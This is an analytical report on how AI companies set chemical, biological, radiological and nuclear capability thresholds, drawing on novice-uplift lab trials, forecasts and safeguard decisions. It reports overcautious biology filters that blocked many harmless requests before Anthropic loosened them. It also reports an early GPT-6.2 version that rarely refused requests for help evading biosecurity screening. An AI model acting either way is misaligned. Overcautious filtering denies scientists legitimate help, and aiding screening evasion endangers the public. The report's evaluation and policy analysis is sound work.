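A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It would probably kill few people, because spreading the material also dilutes it, and any explosive involved might well kill more than the radiation. The disruption could still be enormous, because authorities might have to evacuate an area, examine everyone who had been there, and then clean or demolish buildings.

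A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, gives some idea of this. Scrap collectors took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and people passed around the glowing material they found inside. Four people died. Authorities examined about 112,000 people, found contamination on or in about 250 of them, and demolished several houses.

The accident happened because nobody had secured the machine. Expertise played no part, since the scrap collectors did not know what they had found. Guarding radioactive sources, keeping track of them and replacing them with safer technology would therefore probably prevent more harm than limiting what a chatbot can explain.

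A radiological attack would also be unlikely to meet the companies' definitions of severe harm. An attack that closed a business district for a year might cost billions of dollars and still fall far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions.

### Chemical weapons and the problem of scale

A novice tier fits chemical weapons better, because knowledge is a larger part of the difficulty of making them and many of the materials have ordinary industrial uses. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin, while its biological programme caused no known disease.

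Chemical weapons differ from biological weapons mainly in their reach. A chemical agent does not multiply or start an epidemic, so killing more people takes more of the agent and a better way to spread it. Chemical attacks that killed thousands have come from states, such as Iraq's attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. A small group attempting the same would need far more materials, equipment and people, which a model cannot supply and the police might notice.

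Anthropic made a similar argument in its February 2026 risk report. It expected that chemical attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to reach catastrophic harm, which would give the authorities chances to stop them. The Tokyo subway attack killed at least 13 people, so it would take about 77 such attacks to kill 1,000. If the police had a one in ten chance of catching the group after each attack, it would have roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting that far:

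> 0.9⁷⁶ ≈ 0.0003

This example probably understates the danger of chemical weapons. Aum had made its sarin in a hurry, and a better-prepared attack could have killed many more people. Anthropic therefore still covers chemical weapons in its novice tier, but prioritizes biological agents that could start a pandemic.

Anthropic bases that ranking on natural pandemics rather than past attacks, citing millions of deaths and trillions of dollars in losses from COVID-19. One of its criteria for choosing threats gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless AI might change the pattern. By that criterion alone, biological terrorism would rank low, since the anthrax letters killed fewer people than Aum's sarin. The COVID-19 figures are good evidence of how much damage a disease can do, but they do not show that a novice could cause a pandemic.

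### How OpenAI and Anthropic narrowed their tiers

OpenAI's beta framework covered all four kinds of weapon. In version 2, OpenAI kept biological and chemical abilities among those it tracks most closely and moved nuclear and radiological ones to a list for further research. To be tracked closely, an area must meet five criteria:

- there is a plausible path to severe harm
- tests can measure the relevant abilities
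- the harm would be severe
- attackers could not already cause it without frontier AI
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy

OpenAI did not specify which of these criteria the nuclear category failed. It mentioned physical barriers such as access to fissile material, which make the path to harm less plausible. It also said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which makes the abilities hard to measure. Severity was evidently not the problem, since OpenAI expected nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones and so gave them priority in its research.

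Under the measurement criterion, a danger can drop off the main list because a private company cannot test for it, even if the danger is large. OpenAI partly compensates by building safeguards against high-risk questions about making these weapons and testing how well its models refuse to answer them. If a model gained nuclear or radiological abilities, OpenAI planned to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

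OpenAI also pays less attention to chemical weapons than the name of its "Biological and Chemical" category suggests. It prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category. This works if models improve at biology and chemistry together, but a model that was unusually good at chemistry might cross the threshold unnoticed.

Anthropic narrowed its tier in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI. The weapons threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although Anthropic later said that biological weapons had been a major initial focus of its tests and safeguards. Version 3.0 named only chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, noted that the policy did not explain the change and suggested that Anthropic might now consider radiological and nuclear risks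 unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

Anthropic gave a somewhat different reason in a footnote to its risk report that month. It argued that knowledge can speed up work on chemical and biological weapons much more than work on radiological and nuclear ones, where access to materials is more of a limit. It described the narrower focus as temporary and said it was still working closely with the Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

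This reasoning is persuasive for novices but weaker for states, which can produce their own fissile material. Anthropic's older threshold for moderately resourced state programmes covered CBRN weapons in general. When the company replaced it with a tier for new chemical and biological weapons, it removed the threshold that suited nuclear weapons best.

Another part of the policy might still cover some nuclear work by states. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that include weapons development. But helping a modest state programme would fall far short of that threshold, and for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

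Anthropic's published evidence is narrower still. The risk report's table of tests for "chemical and biological weapons capabilities" lists five kinds of test, all of which concern biology. Outside hackers who try to defeat the company's filters for a reward receive eight harmful questions, all about biology. The Anthropic system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published the same month, has separate sections on chemical risks and on radiological and nuclear risks, but the risk report gives much less evidence about whether Claude could help a novice with a chemical weapon than with a biological one.

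### Why Google and Amazon can keep all four

Google and Amazon each still use a single threshold for all four kinds of weapon. This choice probably has little effect on when their safeguards begin. If help with any one weapon is enough, a model will reach the threshold once it can help with the easiest weapon that is harmful enough to count. A model should be able to help a biologist or a student build a weapon from a known disease long before it could help either of them build a nuclear bomb.

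However, grouping these weapons together can mislead readers about what the threshold covers. Google's framework addresses attackers with low to medium resources, who could hardly build a nuclear weapon, and it has no higher tier for states. Including nuclear weapons therefore has little practical effect. Google does not give separate reasons for including each kind of weapon.

Google's Tracked Capability Level for smaller attacks better fits what a small group might do with chemical or radiological weapons, though Google does not say which weapons it had in mind.

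### A grouping older than AI

In 1948, a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with comparable effects. Cold War armies spoke of "NBC" defence, for nuclear, biological and chemical, and the later term "CBRN" added radiological weapons. The grouping is useful to soldiers and emergency crews, who need detectors, protective clothing and decontamination for all of these threats, but it has little to do with what an attacker would need to know.

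AI companies probably inherited the label from this tradition. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had specialists in all four kinds of weapon test the model. But a company could use the label without putting all four under a novice tier. The commitments companies made at the White House in July 2023 listed biological, chemical and radiological risks but not nuclear ones, and the ministers in Seoul mentioned only chemical and biological weapons.

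### What the law adds

Companies can narrow their own policies, but recent laws still refer to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All four appear in California's definition of catastrophic risk, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic therefore handles legal definitions in separate documents. Its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, written for the Californian law, covers all four kinds of threat.

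OpenAI takes a similar approach in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists CBRN attacks and accidents among the risks it covers. But the framework's novice tier still names only biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI says it builds safeguards mainly against those two. For nuclear and radiological threats, it repeats its reasons from 2025 and promises more research.

The legal definitions matter most for attacks too small to fall under the companies' own tiers. A radiological attack that killed nobody but did more than $1 billion in damage to a financial district would meet California's definition if a model's expert-level help contributed to it. However, California does not require a novice threshold for each weapon, so a company could address nuclear weapons with a classifier like Anthropic's, which works the same way regardless of the user's expertise.

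## What happened when models reached the novice tier?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decided that a new model had come close enough to an entry tier to need a response. None announced that its model could help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic could not rule this out, OpenAI acted without proof of it, and Google found that its model had passed a warning threshold just below the tier.

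### "Reached" and "not ruled out"

Anthropic acted first, with Claude Opus 4 in May. Its policy required it to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. It could no longer do so, and it applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the threshold, which was easy for outsiders to miss. A month later, Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, wrote that models at the ASL-3 level "meet more dangerous capability thresholds".

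OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its users. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High anyway because earlier models had been "on the cusp" and several small improvements could together push a model past the threshold. This reasoning fits OpenAI's use of a fixed 2021 baseline, because small improvements accumulate when each new model is compared with the same starting point.

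On questions about practical know-how, the agent scored higher than about four in five experts with doctorates, but it scored below the median expert at repairing faulty laboratory protocols. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The specialists therefore expected the largest gains to go to people with more training than OpenAI's novices.

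Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* on 1 August 2025. The model had reached the CBRN alert threshold, which meant that Google had found it was close to the tier but had not found that it had crossed it.

| Date | Model | Company's position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the novice tier |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated it as High, without definitive evidence |
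| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached the alert threshold |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Did not reach the alert threshold, under a revised framework |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated it as having novice-tier abilities |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Judged that it had novice-tier abilities |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Did not place it in the next tier up |
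| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Rated both High |

### The wording in 2026

Anthropic now calls its novice tier CB-1 and the tier above it CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities. In September it wrote of Mythos 5.1, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". The change in wording suggests that Anthropic had moved from a precaution to a finding, although one verb in a summary is weak evidence. Anthropic also said it made this judgement "with some uncertainty", which may refer to CB-1, CB-2 or both.

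In the same summary, Anthropic describes CB-1 as help to "synthesize a known weapon", but its policy also requires help with using one. Someone who read only the system card might think the tier covers less of the task than it does.

OpenAI rated both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, High for biology and chemistry, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. ChatGPT agent had the same rating 16 months earlier, so the rating no longer distinguishes a model that barely meets the tier's threshold from one that far exceeds it.

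### Eight weeks in a laboratory

While the companies were making their first decisions, Active Site, an American research non-profit, was testing whether chatbots helped novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without chatbots. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

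Participants worked alone on five low-risk tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

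| Task | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core task) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core task) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people using the internet alone succeeded at all three core tasks, the main measure, compared with four using chatbots. None of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The chatbot group also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and finished growing cells about six days sooner.

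The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but it cannot rule out that a model makes novices 2.2 times as likely to succeed. In the earlier example about the number of possible attackers, an increase of that size was enough for novices to add as much risk as experts.

Its participants closely resembled the novices in the companies' thresholds. About four in five were undergraduates, and a similar share studied science or technology. But they had at most 156 hours, while Anthropic's 2024 policy assumed an attacker with up to a year. With more time, the chatbot group's faster progress might have led to more successes, or the same obstacles might have stopped both groups.

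### What the forecasters expected

The result surprised many specialists. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was reasonable to expect that a beginner with access to such a model would do much better than one without.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

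| | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, although they knew the work best, which is a reason for caution about thresholds that rest on specialists' estimates of what a beginner could do. But they also overestimated beginners who had no chatbot, so laboratory skill was scarcer than they had thought. That fits one of the assumptions behind a novice tier.

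The forecasters also estimated the chance of a very damaging outbreak caused by people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3% if about 5% of novices with chatbots could complete the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% could, and 1.3% if half could. These estimates roughly fit a fixed risk of 0.2% plus another 0.1% that grows in proportion to novices' success:

> 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.7
>
> 0.2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.2

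On this rough reading, the share of the risk that rises with what novices can do is about a third at the lowest success rate and over two-thirds at the middle one. That supports using novices as an indicator. But it does not show that novices would cause those outbreaks, because a model that helped them so much would probably help trained people too. The forecasters' definition also included accidents.

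### How wrong advice held beginners back

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published a study of why the chatbots had helped so little. They examined one step that required no manual skill, in which participants chose pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a method for joining them. By the original count, 56 people in the chatbot group had requested the right pieces. Only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to come from poor laboratory technique.

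The participants' notebooks gave a different picture. Many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and 27 of the 60 people who requested any materials used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part may have been about twice as high as it first appeared:

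> 12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%
>
> 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

The higher figure is an upper estimate, because the people who chose badly might also have failed in the laboratory. Those who chose well may have been more careful at everything. Bad advice is only a partial explanation, because the group without chatbots did about equally well at the task.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and handled poorly written questions better. Novices might therefore get more help from models in a new trial, but testing a new model on old questions cannot show what a person would do with its answers. Before this analysis, the forecasters had predicted that only 7% of novices with chatbots would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026.

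Specialists are better than novices at spotting a model's errors, so an unreliable model is more useful to specialists, and novices have more to gain as it becomes reliable. On this view, the novice tier partly measures a model's reliability, as well as the extent of its knowledge.

### Novices on computer-based tasks

Novices gained far more in a study that required no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Some novices used several models, and others used only the internet. Those with models did better, and on some tests they also outperformed experts.

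The main estimate was that a model made novices 4.16 times as accurate. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that their accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so they still got most answers wrong. Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, and the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical adjustment.

The two trials are compatible. A chatbot could supply much of the knowledge that novices lacked on a written test, but it did not reliably enable novices to complete weeks of practical work. The laboratory trial is closer to the companies' thresholds, which concern making or using a weapon. But the written study shows that inexperienced people can extract useful expertise from a model, which the sceptics had doubted.

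### Did help reach novices before experts?

OpenAI's ratings suggest that, for known weapons, models could help experts before they could help novices. The company raised its CBRN rating from Low to Medium for o1-preview in September 2024, after finding that the model helped trained experts plan an attack significantly more than Google searches did. Ten months later, it first applied its High rating, which covers help to novices. By November 2026, it had not given any model its Critical rating for biology.

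This is the order in OpenAI's 2023 scale, but the evidence for the gap between experts and novices is weaker than the dates suggest. OpenAI concluded that o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices because it could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. The blog Planned Obsolescence objected that this conclusion relied on three multiple-choice tests. On one, the final model scored 81% and experts with internet access scored about 79%. OpenAI gave no expert score for the second. On the third, a nearly finished version scored 39% and experts scored 60%, but the experts used specialised software that the model lacked. OpenAI may therefore have underestimated how much o1-preview helped novices. It may also have overestimated how much ChatGPT agent helped them, since it treated that model as High only as a precaution.

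No similar trial has compared novices with experts in a laboratory. The Active Site trial had no trained group, although Active Site suggests extending the method to people such as doctoral students. For now, the claim that experts gain first from help with known weapons rests on written tests, specialists' opinions and the general point that experts need less help.

The frameworks predict that models will help novices with known weapons before they help experts make new ones. Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions fit that prediction so far. However, in June 2026 Anthropic called its decision not to place Mythos 5 in CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A month earlier, Anthropic had rewritten CB-2 so that a model reaches it only by replacing a scarce specialist, and a model can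 help a skilled team a great deal without doing that.

### The scientists whom Anthropic blocked

In September 2026, Anthropic published evidence of how people actually used Claude in its third misuse report since March 2025. It had found unnamed users whose research could have led to biological weapons. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help writing a grant application for research that might make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines and treatments.

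People who apply for research grants are usually trained scientists with access to a laboratory, so this user was probably not a novice. A company may therefore need to consider trained people even when its main threshold concerns novices. The user may not have wanted a weapon, since a scientist with ordinary motives might make the same request and an attacker might have little reason to seek a funder's attention.

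The report also cannot show what share of attackers are trained. Anthropic chose the cases as its "most notable and novel" findings and warned that they were not typical. If it had blocked 1,000 crude requests from amateurs and one sophisticated grant application, it would probably have published the application. Amateurs might also give up after a refusal, leaving little to investigate, while skilled users could hide their purpose well enough that the company never noticed them.

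In explaining its safeguards, Anthropic said that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a "sophisticated user" with dangerous biological research. It had therefore aimed their safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. It could no longer give the same assurance about its newer models, so it restricted a wider range of biological questions. Concern about skilled users thus led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards before it had placed any model in CB-2.

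### What the tier still does

The tier still sets minimum safeguards for leading models after all of them have reached it, and it can separate them from smaller models that a company might want to release with fewer restrictions. Companies then have to decide how strict the safeguards should be and who may bypass them.

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable as the version for all users, with strong biology and hacking safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Both versions have the same abilities before safeguards, so the difference in protection depends on whom Anthropic trusts, not on the threshold.

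Anthropic can also change the filters without changing the tier. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% because too many harmless requests had triggered them. Fable still blocked work that could serve both research and weapons, in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change probably mattered much more to biologists than whether Anthropic "treated" or "judged" the model as past CB-1.

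Outside testers now also examine the safeguards closely. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in the model's biological abilities. Its most important finding was that an early version, with OpenAI's separate filters turned off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, as the versions with full safeguards had done throughout. The model would have been rated High with or without this weakness.

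Tests of ability have meanwhile become harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biology tests for High and Critical. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes exploratory tests of research-level skills, which matter mainly to experts. In one, the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments. Another tests whether it can invent methods for computational biology.

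Anthropic also observes expert teams at work. The blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise with two research scenarios, each with 16 participants. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

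The time saved is large, but an estimate of working days does not show whether the model can replace a rare specialist, which CB-2 requires. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not reached CB-2, but wanted Anthropic to specify what result would have changed its decision.
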